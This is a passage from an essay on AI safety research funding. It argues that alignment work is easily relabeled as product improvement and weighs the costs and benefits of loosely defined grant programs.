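### Why safety research is easy to relabel

It is fairly easy to tell whether a project is about malaria, but harder to tell whether one is about alignment, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. A researcher trying to make a coding agent follow long instructions more reliably, for example, can accurately call her work either alignment or product improvement. Having an expert read her proposal without the label would do little to settle whether it should count as alignment.

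Funders' own definitions allow for this. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* welcomes proposals that don't match its listed questions if they clearly advance the same scientific objective. This flexibility makes sense because priorities change so quickly that a strict list would soon be out of date, but it also makes it easier to fit existing work to the program. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* treats alignment as one part of "AI resilience," which also includes public infrastructure and industry coordination, so spending on resilience could grow a lot without much more alignment research.

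The case against relabeling is stronger here than it was in nanotechnology. AI companies already have a reason to pay for more reliable products, so a grant for that work may add nothing. It may also displace a project that no company wants, such as an independent check of companies' safety claims. Some relabeled work could also speed up AI capabilities, which would leave less time for alignment. In the five-year example, if a third of the 60 additional researcher-years would have happened anyway, only 40 would be new. The surge would then require each of those 40 to be worth 4.5 units instead of 3, unless relabeling also made the growth less disruptive.

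However, companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products. A loosely defined program can also attract skilled AI researchers who would not have applied to a narrow one. Some may move closer to the funder's problem in their next project, as nanotechnology researchers did when their funders began to ask for more. Excluding anyone whose work has commercial uses would shut out many of the people who understand AI systems best.

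A funder can therefore learn more by asking whether an AI company would pay for a project anyway than by arguing over whether it counts as alignment, because even a project that clearly counts is a poor use of a grant if a company was about to do it. Funders will often be unsure what a company would do, and companies' priorities change.
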